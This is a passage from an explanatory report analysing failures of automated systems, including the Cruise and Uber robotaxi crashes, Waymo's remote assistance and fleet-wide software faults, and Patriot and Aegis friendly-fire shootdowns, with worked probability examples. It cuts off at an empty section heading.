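Cruise's senior leaders and more than 100 employees knew about the dragging by the next morning. The company had spent the night rebutting news stories that blamed its car for the whole accident and did not mention the Nissan, and it continued to do so after learning about the dragging. Well into the afternoon, its press staff told reporters that the car had come to a complete stop immediately after hitting the pedestrian.

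Cruise planned to play the full video for regulators and wait for questions. Notes from a meeting to prepare for a briefing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, recorded the car's second movement as the "Biggest issue candidly". Nobody from Cruise mentioned the movement in the briefing. The video kept freezing because of a poor internet connection, and a Cruise lawyer who attended wrote afterwards that it had cut out before the car moved again. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video that afternoon.

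Cruise's one-day and ten-day written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging, although NHTSA required a description of events before, during and after a crash. Cruise had delegated the reports to a paralegal, who said he did not know about the dragging when he wrote the first. Cruise's procedures let him file the second without review if he thought there was nothing new to add. This was a system-level failure of the organisation because more than 100 people knew about the dragging, but no procedure ensured that the person writing the reports was told.

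Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead. That conclusion needs some caution because the firm interviewed 88 current and former Cruise employees and contractors but no regulators, and it could not determine which video Cruise had shown the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV).

The omission mattered for safety as well as trust. On 3 October, Cruise's engineers asked whether to ground the fleet until they could improve its detection of pedestrians underneath a car or outside the area immediately around it. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer decided that the data did not justify grounding the cars, and Vogt reportedly called the accident an "edge case". A regulator that knew about the dragging could have challenged that decision straight away.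 The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. According to Cruise, the DMV's reasons included the company's failure to disclose the dragging at their first meeting.

Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that, as a result, Vogt resigned, Cruise dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its employees, and state and federal agencies, including the US Department of Justice, opened investigations. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (Koopman, 2024) cites a press report that Cruise paid the pedestrian more than $8 million. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

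### Which single correction would have prevented the harm?

Few of the factors that contributed to either crash were component errors. In Tempe, the software mislabelled Herzberg, the operator broke the rule on phone use, and supervisors seldom made the checks that could have caught the operator doing so. In San Francisco, the software located the impact on the wrong side of the car and failed to track the legs it had briefly detected, and the map contained an error. The other factors, including Uber's braking delay and Cruise's rule for pulling over, worked as designed. Neither company has published full specifications, so classifying the factors this way involves some judgement.

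| Crash | Single correction | Likely effect | Weakness that remains or appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | Label Herzberg steadily as a pedestrian | Prevents the crash | The software still forgets any object whose label changes |
| Uber | Keep earlier positions when a label changes | Prevents the crash | The car still waits a second in a sudden emergency |
| Uber | Remove the one-second delay | Lowers the impact speed a little | False alarms cause sudden braking |
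| Uber | Leave Volvo's braking on | Prevents the crash or makes it much milder | The two systems can interfere with each other |
| Uber | Have an attentive operator | Prevents the crash | The next operator has the same monotonous task |
| Cruise | Brake when the Nissan hits the pedestrian | Prevents the robotaxi from hitting her | The car stops for some events that never reach its lane |
| Cruise | Label the pedestrian steadily | None on the dragging | The car still pulls over after a supposed side impact |
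| Cruise | Locate the impact correctly | Prevents the dragging | A person hit by the car's side could still end up underneath |
| Cruise | Correct the map | Prevents the dragging | The car still pulls over from any inner lane |
| Cruise | Stay still after hitting a possible person | Prevents the dragging | Stopped cars block traffic until someone releases them |

Of the possible fixes for the Tempe crash, leaving Volvo's automatic braking on has the strongest evidence. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement, and its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo ran this simulation and assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, also drove a standard XC90 at a dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed substantially before hitting it. Volvo's braking would have worked however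 Uber's software classified Herzberg. To keep it on, though, Uber later had to change its radar frequency and agree with Volvo on which system's brake commands took priority.

The case for the two software corrections is weaker because nobody has tested either one alone. Uber simulated the crash with its September 2018 software, which identified Herzberg 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. But by then Uber had changed several things, including how the software kept track of objects and whether it accounted for pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks.

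Removing the delay would have achieved little by itself. Under Uber's limits, braking could increase by only 5 metres per second squared each second, so it needed 1.4 seconds to reach the maximum of 7. Only 1.2 seconds remained before impact. A rough calculation from the car's recorded speeds suggests that it would still have hit Herzberg at 31 to 35 mph, or at about 22 mph with the limit Uber adopted later, 20 metres per second squared each second. Sudden braking can also lead to a collision from behind. In 25 of 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in autonomous mode, another vehicle rear-ended the test car. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after removing the delay, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph.

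Exponent concluded that the robotaxi in San Francisco might not have been able to avoid the pedestrian even if it had reacted to the Nissan hitting her, but this is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own timings. The Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did, and Exponent calculated that a braking command 0.78 seconds before the robotaxi's impact would have avoided her completely. The software therefore had about 2.1 seconds to start braking. Exponent estimated that human drivers take 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, so a person would probably have braked too late, but a computer could respond faster.

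Better labelling would not have prevented the dragging, because after a collision Cruise's software treated every object that was not a vehicle as a pedestrian. Correcting the map probably would have prevented it, but only because the car happened to be in the outermost lane. Even with a corrected map and a more accurate impact location, the software would still have allowed the car to drive away from collisions based on its own estimate of what had happened.

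A rule to stay still after hitting anything that might be a person does not depend on that guess, so it is the most robust correction for the dragging. It would not have prevented the first impact. It could also leave cars blocking traffic, which Cruise's cars moved aside to avoid, and a stationary car can delay an ambulance. With nobody in the driver's seat, remote staff or emergency crews at the scene would have to decide when the car may move again.

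## What fails when robotaxis work as a fleet with remote staff?

When a robotaxi stops because it is unsure, someone has to tell it when it may go. Companies give that job to a small remote staff who serve thousands of cars, all running the same software. A failure can therefore begin outside any one car, when the staff give a wrong answer, cars have to wait in a queue for answers, or a software release is faulty. Most of the public evidence comes from Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company. In the best-documented case, its cars repeatedly passed stopped school buses.

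### Remote assistance as part of the system

The companies call this help remote assistance. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), its agents do not watch the cars continuously. In uncertain situations, the software sends an agent a question, and it can use or reject the answer. In February 2026, about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one agent for about 43 cars. The fleet provided over 400,000 rides a week.

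Waymo says its remote assistance is not remote driving. The company told Congress that its staff had never driven a robotaxi remotely on American roads, according to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Some staff can prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 mph, but they had done so only in training.

A remote agent's answer can change what a car does. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter to Waymo about school buses, defines the system under investigation as everything "on or off the vehicle" that contributes to the automated driving. That includes the agents, their screens and the questions the software sends them.

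Nobody outside the companies knows how much the cars depend on remote workers. For its report *Remote Back Seat Operators*, Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked seven companies how often these workers assist their cars, and all seven refused to say.

### A wrong answer in Austin

On 12 January 2026, at about 7:55 a.m., a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped on an undivided road to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so Texas law required other drivers to stop. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) uses video to reconstruct how an automated vehicle then passed the bus.

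An empty Waymo approaching a school bus from the opposite direction was the first vehicle to stop. Three vehicles then passed the bus on its own side of the road. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth vehicle passed before an agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind followed it. The NTSB counted six vehicles, including the Waymo, that passed the bus. There was no crash.

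The remote agent made an error by giving the wrong answer. But the car had already acted correctly, and it switched from a legal action to an illegal one because of the procedure for resolving its uncertainty. The agent's check could overturn a correct decision as well as catch a mistake.

The rule for combining the agent's answer with the car's own software matters a great deal. As an invented example, suppose cars send queries to remote agents at 1,000 buses with active signals, and the agents answer correctly 99% of the time. If the cars act on the answers alone, they will pass 10 of those buses. Now suppose a car moves only if the agent reports no active signals and its own software also detects none. If the software misses the signals at 20% of these difficult buses, independently of the agents' errors, the cars will pass only 2. However, under this rule a car will sometimes wait behind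 a bus whose signals are off.

Waymo says its software can reject an agent's suggestion, and every company that Senator Edward J. Markey's office questioned gave a similar assurance. The senator's staff argue that the Austin case, in which the software did not reject the agent's answer, casts doubt on this assurance. They also ask whether the agent had an American driving licence and whether a slow connection delivered outdated information. Neither seems a likely explanation, because the agent worked in Michigan, where Waymo's typical one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds, and the stop arms were still out when the car set off. The agent's view on the screen and the time available to look at it probably mattered more, but the NTSB has not published either.

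### The recall and the violations that followed it

Waymo had finished fixing its software's behaviour around school buses two months before the Austin case. NHTSA had begun investigating in October 2025, after a car in Atlanta left a side street, crossed in front of a stopped bus near students getting off, and turned left around it.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explained the cause of many such violations. Its software already had features that kept its cars from holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. On 20 August 2025, Waymo released a version that used a new method to predict what other road users would do. As a result, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as being in the way of that bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the path.

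This is the kind of interaction Leveson describes, although no collision resulted. Getting out of a bus's way is sensible on most roads, and the feature had not caused this behaviour before. The new prediction method made the old feature dangerous, and testing either one alone might not have revealed the danger.

The first known case came on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then passed it. Engineers identified the cause in October, and Waymo corrected the software in all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. It decided on a formal recall on 2 December, after it had fixed every car. Waymo knew of 12 citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

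The violations continued after the update. On 20 November the Austin school district asked Waymo to stop operating while students were getting on and off buses, and the district says Waymo refused. By 1 December Waymo had received its 20th citation there since the start of the school year, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). By the time the NTSB opened its own investigation in January, Waymo had committed at least four violations since the update, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports another case, on 25 March.

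In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall fixed the problem, covering 2,895 Waymo cars. It did so because most of the school bus incidents it knew of had happened after Waymo completed the repair. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that NHTSA also wants to find the causes of those later incidents. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* quotes Waymo's reply that it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026.

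Waymo's reply is some evidence of improvement, but it is weaker than it sounds because schools close for the summer and a citation depends on somebody recording and reporting the violation. Waymo also said in January that none of the Austin incidents involved a collision and that its cars did better around school buses than human drivers, who had committed more than 10,000 violations a year in the district. That total is hard to compare with Waymo's two dozen, because there are far more human drivers than Waymos. NHTSA has asked Waymo how many stopped school buses each of its cars has encountered, which would allow a fair comparison.

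The later violations likely happened because a car can end up passing a school bus in several ways. The recall stopped the software from prioritizing a clear path for other vehicles over waiting for the bus, but it could not correct a wrong answer from remote staff in Michigan. NHTSA has not said how many of the later incidents involved remote staff. The NTSB expected its investigation to take 12 to 14 months, so its findings should appear in early 2027.

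### The San Francisco power cut

Remote staff who fall behind on requests can stop hundreds of cars, while a single wrong answer affects only one. On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and turned off the traffic lights there. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but they sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but as the evening went on, requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, and cars waited at junctions.

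Waymo reported to California's utilities commission that its cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself, and in the rest somebody had to come and move the car. A spokesperson told The Voice of San Francisco that just over 800 cars had entered the area, so they averaged about two long stops each. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

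Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the robotaxis' trouble during the power cut was an "operational management failure" and did not look like a software failure in the cars. It was also a common-cause failure, because the power cut made hundreds of cars need help at once.

Arithmetic shows why a remote staff large enough for ordinary days can still be overwhelmed. Waymo does not disclose how often its cars ask for help, so all the numbers here are invented except the 3,000 cars and 70 agents. Suppose each car asks a question about once every two hours and each answer takes one minute. The fleet then sends an average of 25 questions a minute, and the agents can answer 70. If the cars ask independently, the number of questions per minute typically varies from the average by about 5, the square root of 25. Seventy questions in a minute would exceed the average by nine times that amount,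 which would practically never happen.

Suppose a power cut affects 600 of the cars, and each of them sends a question after every five minutes of driving. At first they send 120 questions a minute while the other 2,400 cars still send 20, for a total of 140. That is twice what the agents can handle, so a queue forms. It eventually stops growing because waiting cars send no new questions. By then the agents are answering about 50 questions a minute from the affected area, so each of the 600 cars gets an answer about every 12 minutes, driving for five of those minutes and standing still for seven.

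| Situation | Agents | Minutes per question, including the wait | Cars standing still, out of 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 70 | 1 | 5 |
| Power cut | 70 | 7 | 350 |
| Power cut, more staff | 100 | 2.5 | 200 |
| Power cut, many more staff | 130 | 1 | 100 |
| Power cut, cars ask every 15 minutes | 70 | 1 | 40 |

In this example, having the cars send a third as many questions helps more than adding 60 agents, which would bring the team to 130 and leave about 105 of them idle on an ordinary day. But with fewer questions, the agents would also check fewer of the cars' decisions at dark junctions. The agents serve every city, so a car in Phoenix would join the same queue as the cars in San Francisco unless the staff gave it priority.

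The arithmetic leaves out some complications. Stanford CIS pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order, which is difficult if remote assistance treats each car as independent. Waymo's hotline for first responders, the city's way of getting stuck cars moved, was also overloaded when the most cars were stuck. San Francisco's emergency department called it 31 times, and one of the department's staff spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo gave the surge of requests from its cars as a reason for the slow answers on that line too.

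According to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), Waymo cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters going to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut. The city acknowledged that its records could not fully show the effects on emergency services.

Waymo has since updated the whole fleet's software to give the cars more information about regional power cuts, Smart Cities Dive reported. The company also told the city that it had improved its staffing for major incidents, but at a hearing in March 2026 its representatives could not say how many people it had added. One said the company can add agents as demand rises. This approach works for a busy Friday evening, but a power cut can raise demand within minutes. In KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), city supervisor Myrna Melgar described the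 support operation as adequate for "the day-to-day" but not for a disaster. A California law now requires companies to connect first responders to a person within 30 seconds. On 4 July 2026 Waymo's cars were part of another traffic breakdown in San Francisco, and KQED reported that a supervisor had sent the company a letter of inquiry about it.

### How fast to drive past a school

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The car appears to have detected her and braked, so the dispute is mainly about how fast it was driving before then.

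The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) reports that five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign by the school at about 8:30 a.m. The girl got out of the last one and ran into the road between it and a large SUV in front. The Waymo, coming the other way at 17 mph, braked, hit her near its right headlight and stopped almost immediately. She walked to the kerb with minor injuries. The car stayed in its lane until a remote agent, who had called the emergency services, directed it to the side of the road. This was safer than what happened in the Cruise crash, where the car pulled over by itself with a person underneath.

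The speed limit at that spot was 25 mph, so 17 mph was legal. But the car was only about 40 feet (12 metres) past the end of a 15 mph zone, a distance it would cover in 1.6 seconds at 17 mph. According to School Bus Fleet, Waymo stressed that the child "suddenly entered the roadway" from behind an SUV. Under NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), investigators will examine the broader question of whether the car showed appropriate caution given the school, the time of day and the children nearby. A crossing guard and double-parked vehicles were also in the area.

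Small differences in speed matter a lot at such distances. Suppose a child appears 6 metres ahead, the brakes act after half a second, and the car then slows by 7 metres per second every second. A car travelling at 17 mph hits the child at about 12 mph. At 15 mph, the impact is at about 6 mph, and at 10 mph the car stops with more than 2 metres to spare. These figures are hypothetical, since neither agency has published the distance or the speed at impact in Santa Monica, but they show why good detection and hard braking cannot make up for driving too fast for the street. A careful human driver might have slowed down because it was drop-off time, before any child was visible. Whether Waymo's software should do the same is a decision about its operational design domain and driving rules, which testing the pedestrian detector would not settle.

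### One software version in every car

Robotaxis with the same software are likely to misread the same road sign, whereas when one human driver misreads a sign, the drivers behind may read it correctly. On 19 April 2026 Waymo recorded five cases in Phoenix of its cars driving past ramp-closure signs into planned freeway construction zones, after one such case eight days earlier. It restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars responded to closures. On 18 May seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into lanes with active construction.

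NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 3,871 cars and gives two causes. The software sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone, and it sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. The second cause resembles the school-bus fault, because in both cases a rule that was reasonable by itself took precedence over a more important one. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, began updating the software on 16 June and started returning to freeways on 25 June. Part of the remedy was to make more remote assistance available to cars that enter a construction zone, which gives the remote staff more work.

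The problem continued after the repair. On 5 November three Waymo cars entered a closed construction area on US Route 101 near Burlingame, and the next day another tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic on a San Francisco freeway. On 11 November the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways. The DMV said the cars "pose an imminent hazard to public safety", according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The ban will last until Waymo demonstrates effective corrections, Kelety reported in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Waymo replied that the construction-zone incidents on Route 101 had involved no injuries or collisions, and it temporarily restricted freeway driving in its other markets.

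A shared cause would produce clusters like these. If three cars with the same software reach the same coned-off area and one drives in, the other two probably will too. A risk estimate that treats the cars as independent drivers will therefore make such clusters look almost impossible.

Shared software makes repairs fast for the same reason. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo detected floodwater on a 40 mph road, slowed down and drove in anyway. The same day, Waymo restricted where and when all 3,791 of its driverless cars could operate, using weather controls and map changes, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). But an incomplete repair leaves every car at risk, and any update can introduce a new fault, as the August 2025 release did.

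A company can limit the damage by giving new software to a few cars first, although rare faults then take longer to appear. In a fleet that provides 400,000 rides a week, a fault that occurs once in 100,000 rides will appear about four times in the first week if every car has the new version. If only 1% of the cars have it, the fault will take about 25 weeks on average to appear once.

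## Why have automated air defences shot down friendly aircraft?

An air defence crew may have less than ten seconds to decide whether an object on radar is a missile, so crews rely heavily on software to tell missiles from aircraft. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's ground-based Patriot missile system shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg, which uses the Aegis system to connect its radar, displays and weapons, shot down another Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missed a second.

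Patriot and Aegis mainly use rule-based automation rather than machine learning. The shootdowns are good evidence about problems that could arise with either kind of software, such as crews trusting a display too much or rare false alarms adding up, but poor evidence about how often, or in what way, a learned classifier would err. Paul Scharre's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) describes an experiment in which neural networks identified animals and other objects, with more than 99.6% confidence, in patterns that people saw as static or wavy lines. Patriot operators can learn which objects their software tends to confuse, but a neural network's mistakes may follow no pattern that a person would recognise.

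### Patriot's automatic mode

Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must authorise each shot, and an automatic mode, which fires unless the crew intervenes. John Hawley worked with Patriot for more than 35 years as an Army psychologist. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he reports that one of the manufacturer's engineers told him the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Army could tolerate a high risk of error in a nuclear war. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where many more objects could be mistaken for a missile.

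At first, the Army told Patriot crews not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to manage each step of an interception. Patriot's apparent success made the Army more willing to trust the automation. Hawley's 1992 warning against this had no effect, and the Army went on to reduce Patriot crews' experience and training.

### The Tornado and the F/A-18

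On 24 March 2003, Patriot's software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft in that war, but crews could fire at such missiles in self-defence. Identification friend or foe (IFF), the radio equipment that identifies military aircraft to their own side, should have prevented the mistake. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that IFF "performed very poorly" in the war, as it had in many training exercises.

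Accounts differ on whether the crew had to approve the shot. According to Scharre, the battery was in a semi-autonomous mode and an operator approved it. Hawley's account suggests that the battery was in automatic mode, in which the crew could only have stopped the shot. Either way, nobody rejected the software's label in the few seconds available.

Commanders then wanted a second check before any further shot, so they ordered the batteries to keep their launchers on standby. The batteries stayed in automatic mode but could not fire until somebody switched a launcher back to ready. On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because of electromagnetic interference. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but because the batteries were still in automatic mode, a launcher fired. The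 interceptor's own seeker probably found the F/A-18 while searching for the missile.

The standby rule was a reasonable precaution, and automatic mode served a purpose against ballistic missiles, but together they meant that an order to prepare had the same effect as an order to fire.

The Defense Science Board gives a simpler explanation, that Patriot classified the F/A-18 itself as a ballistic missile. Better aircraft-recognition software would not necessarily have removed a false track caused by interference, so the choice of remedy depends on which explanation is correct. Scharre adds that Army investigators never established why the interceptor hit the F/A-18, so the seeker explanation is likely but unconfirmed.

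An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not aborted the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, because both crews had done what the Army had trained them to do.

### Isolated batteries and trusting crews

A crew that doubted the software had little other information to check it against. The Defense Science Board found that Patriot, the Air Force's airborne radar aircraft and the Navy's Aegis ships did not reliably share data or match their tracks of the same object. A Patriot battery's closest connection was to its battalion headquarters, and even that was sometimes weak.

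Crews also had little reason to doubt the software. The Board found that the Army had trained them to trust it under a largely automatic procedure designed for heavy missile attacks. An earlier study by the same psychologist, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), shows that the problem went back years. Tests before the war had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it tracked. Software upgrades did not fully correct this, and the Army did not cover the problem in operator training. Developers assumed that crews would make up for the software's errors, but nobody tested whether they could.

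The training made crews unlikely to correct the software's mistakes. The Army's inquiry criticised it for emphasising "rote drills" over judgement. A crew could perform every drill correctly without having practised what to do when the software was wrong. The Army also often put inexperienced people in key positions.

The Army later changed Patriot's software, added oversight of firing decisions and taught crews to question the system's classifications. But in its 2006 tests of new software, mistaken engagements of friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were still common. One organisational reason, according to Hawley, is that the Army's evaluators could make equipment managers produce a plan to correct faulty equipment but had no authority to demand a similar plan from the commands responsible for training. In 2017 he wrote that training was still too short, and that incidents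 like those of 2003 still occurred when tests departed from the script.

### How rare errors become several shootdowns

Even a very accurate classifier will produce false alarms if it examines enough friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board counted nine engagements of enemy missiles in 30 days of war. In the same period, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties (flights by one aircraft), more than 4,000 for each missile engagement. About 60 Patriot batteries, each with its own radar, were in the area. If every battery had observed every sortie once, they would have made about 2.46 million observations (41,000 × 60). No battery could see the whole area, but each could observe the same flight repeatedly, and the Board thought the total might have been in the millions.

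Nobody has published Patriot's false-alarm rate, so the rates here are assumptions. Suppose the software mislabels a friendly aircraft as a missile once in 100,000 observations, and that IFF and the crew together catch nine in ten of those errors. The software would then report about 25 false missiles, and Patriot would fire at two or three friendly aircraft. With only 9 real missiles to report, about a quarter of the software's missile reports would be correct, even though it labels friendly aircraft correctly 99.999% of the time.

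| Assumed false alarms | False missiles reported | Friendly aircraft fired at | Share of all engagements, with 9 real missiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 observations | 246 | 25 | 73% |
| 1 in 100,000 observations | 25 | 2.5 | 21% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 observations | 2.5 | 0.25 | 3% |

Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in 11 engagements, or 18%, which Hawley calls unacceptable. The same two shootdowns amount to one in about 20,500 sorties. The first figure measures how often Patriot hit a friendly aircraft when it fired, and the second measures the average risk to a friendly aircraft on each flight. Quoting only one of them can make Patriot look either very dangerous or very safe.

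The 18% also depends heavily on how few missiles Iraq fired. If Patriot had engaged 900 missiles and still shot down two aircraft, the share would have been about 0.2%. And 11 engagements are too few for a precise estimate. If each had the same independent chance of being a mistake, a 95% confidence interval for that chance would run from about 2% to 52%.

The calculation treats all observations alike, but errors are likely to cluster. An aircraft whose IFF is not working stays hard to identify on every radar sweep, and every battery with the same software may misidentify it. The average error rate is therefore a poor estimate of the risk on a particular flight.

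The Board recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft. In the example, if corridors meant that Patriot didn't have to classify nine in ten friendly flights, the expected number of mistaken shots would fall from about 2.5 to 0.25, the same improvement as cutting the false-alarm rate tenfold. But corridors work only if pilots can follow them and every battery's crew knows where they are.

### USS Gettysburg

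The cruiser Gettysburg was responsible for defending the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman and its escorts from air attack. On the night of 21–22 December 2024, after American aircraft had attacked Houthi targets in Yemen, the Houthis fired drones and anti-ship missiles at the ships. As the carrier's jets returned, the Gettysburg fired two missiles about a minute apart. The two crew members of one F/A-18 ejected before the first missile hit it, and rescuers recovered both. The second missile missed another F/A-18 by about 100 feet (30 metres), according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025).

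Patriot's software had classified aircraft as missiles, and its crews believed it. The Gettysburg's screens, by contrast, showed the returning jets as unknown contacts, and the crew concluded that they were cruise missiles. The captain then decided to fire. Human control over firing did not prevent the mistake, because the crew and captain had a poor picture of what was in the air.

Several sources of information had failed or were weaker than usual. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes the Navy's investigation in most detail. Link 16, the radio network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had worked poorly for weeks and repeatedly dropped out. The ship's IFF had several intermittent faults, which sometimes left old information on the screen. The cruiser had also reduced its radar coverage so that its helicopter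 could land, and a radar aircraft overhead was having radar problems too.

A shift change made this worse. According to The Washington Times (2025), the new team in the combat information centre, where the crew tracks and engages targets, did not know that IFF was malfunctioning. A crew that does not know about such a failure will be far too confident that a contact that does not reply is hostile. For example, suppose ten friendly jets and one missile are approaching a ship. If IFF works and receives no reply from a friendly jet only 1% of the time, a contact that does not reply has about a 91% chance of being the missile. If IFF has failed completely, none of the 11 contacts appears to reply, and each has about a 9% chance of being the missile.

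The crew also lacked information about the strikes. The Gettysburg had not helped plan them, and members of the watch team did not understand when or how the aircraft would return. Air Force Times reports that commanders had reassigned some of the strike aircraft to air defence during the night, which surprised the captain. Observers on the cruiser thought all friendly aircraft had already landed, so any unidentified object heading towards the carrier would have looked like a threat.

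More practice together might have exposed these problems. The Gettysburg had operated with the rest of the group for only seven of the previous 45 days. A shortage of refuelling ships had cut a planned joint exercise from ten days to two. One strike group official told investigators that they had never had the chance to find out what did not work and try something else.

The crew took longer to correct the mistake than to make it. A lawyer on the strike group's staff noticed friendly markings on a track that the crew had identified as a cruise missile, and somebody called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." But the officer in charge of the battle watch did not give the order to cease fire until almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement. The cruiser also tracked a third friendly jet but did not fire at it.

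Despite the faulty equipment, the Navy's investigators concluded that the captain's decision was wrong given all the information available to him. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* quotes them as calling it "neither reasonable nor prudent". The investigators also found that people across the group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown but did not challenge the error forcefully. The fleet commander admitted that he had failed to assess how much risk had built up from poor equipment and limited training.

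These findings are compatible, since the captain could have made a poor decision in a situation that his superiors should never have allowed to develop. The Navy removed many of the investigation's conclusions from the public version, which makes it harder to judge how poor the decision was. The Washington Times reports that "multiple data points" should have shown that the jets were friendly. If so, the captain's error was more serious than that of the tactical director in 2003, who gave an order without realising that it would launch a missile.

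The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis and has begun 15 training initiatives. A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF problem affected other ships as well as cruisers, so it may be a common-cause failure across the fleet. Better software should make IFF fail less often, but watch teams will still need clear warnings and a proper handover between shifts to know when it has failed.

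### Scharre's argument about repeated errors

The Gettysburg fired twice before its crew understood what was happening. Scharre argues that an autonomous weapon could do much more damage in the same way, because it selects and attacks targets without human approval. He defines a weapon's damage potential as the harm it could do between when it starts to fail and when a person can correct it. This depends on how destructive each shot is, how fast the weapon fires, how much ammunition it carries, how far it can travel and how soon somebody can intervene.

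He compares four weapons that attack radars, two existing munitions and two hypothetical drones, and supposes that they all have the same fault, which makes them mistake friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars.

| Weapon | Who selects the target | Damage one weapon could do before correction |
|---|---|---|
| HARM, a homing missile | A person, before launch | One wrong target, within a small area |
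| Harpy, which can search for over 2.5 hours | The weapon | One wrong target, anywhere in a wide area |
| Drone that asks for approval | A person approves each target | Usually one wrong target before the person can stop it |
| Fully autonomous drone | The weapon | Wrong targets until its missiles run out |

The comparison shows that a person who fails to prevent the first mistaken shot can still prevent the second by refusing to approve it. Suppose a faulty weapon that fires without approval finds a new false target every 20 seconds, and its operators take two minutes to notice and stop it. It will attack about six targets, or about 60 if ten such weapons have the same fault at once. If each shot needs approval and the operators recognise the error after the first one, each weapon will attack only one target.

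Scharre is especially concerned that weapons with identical software could fail together, as robotaxis have, whereas thousands of soldiers are unlikely to make the same mistake. However, human operators vary less than this argument assumes if they share the same training and rely on the same displays. The Army, for example, had taught Patriot crews in general to trust the software.

The real shootdowns support only part of the argument. None involved a weapon that kept attacking friendly aircraft until it ran out of missiles. Nine days passed between the two Patriot shootdowns, long enough for commanders to introduce the standby rule. After the second, the Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire, and Patriot fired no more missiles in that war. People did limit the damage, but the standby rule also helped cause the second shootdown. On the Gettysburg, approval by the captain did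 not prevent the second missile launch. A human check limits repeated errors only if the person learns quickly that the first shot was wrong.

Scharre and Hawley both regard the Patriot shootdowns as inevitable "normal accidents" in Perrow's sense. Some accidents of this kind can reasonably be expected over a long enough period, but "inevitable" is too strong for these cases. The Army knew about the poor IFF and the misclassifications before 2003, and the Navy concluded that the 2024 shootdown was preventable.

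### The case for automatic fire

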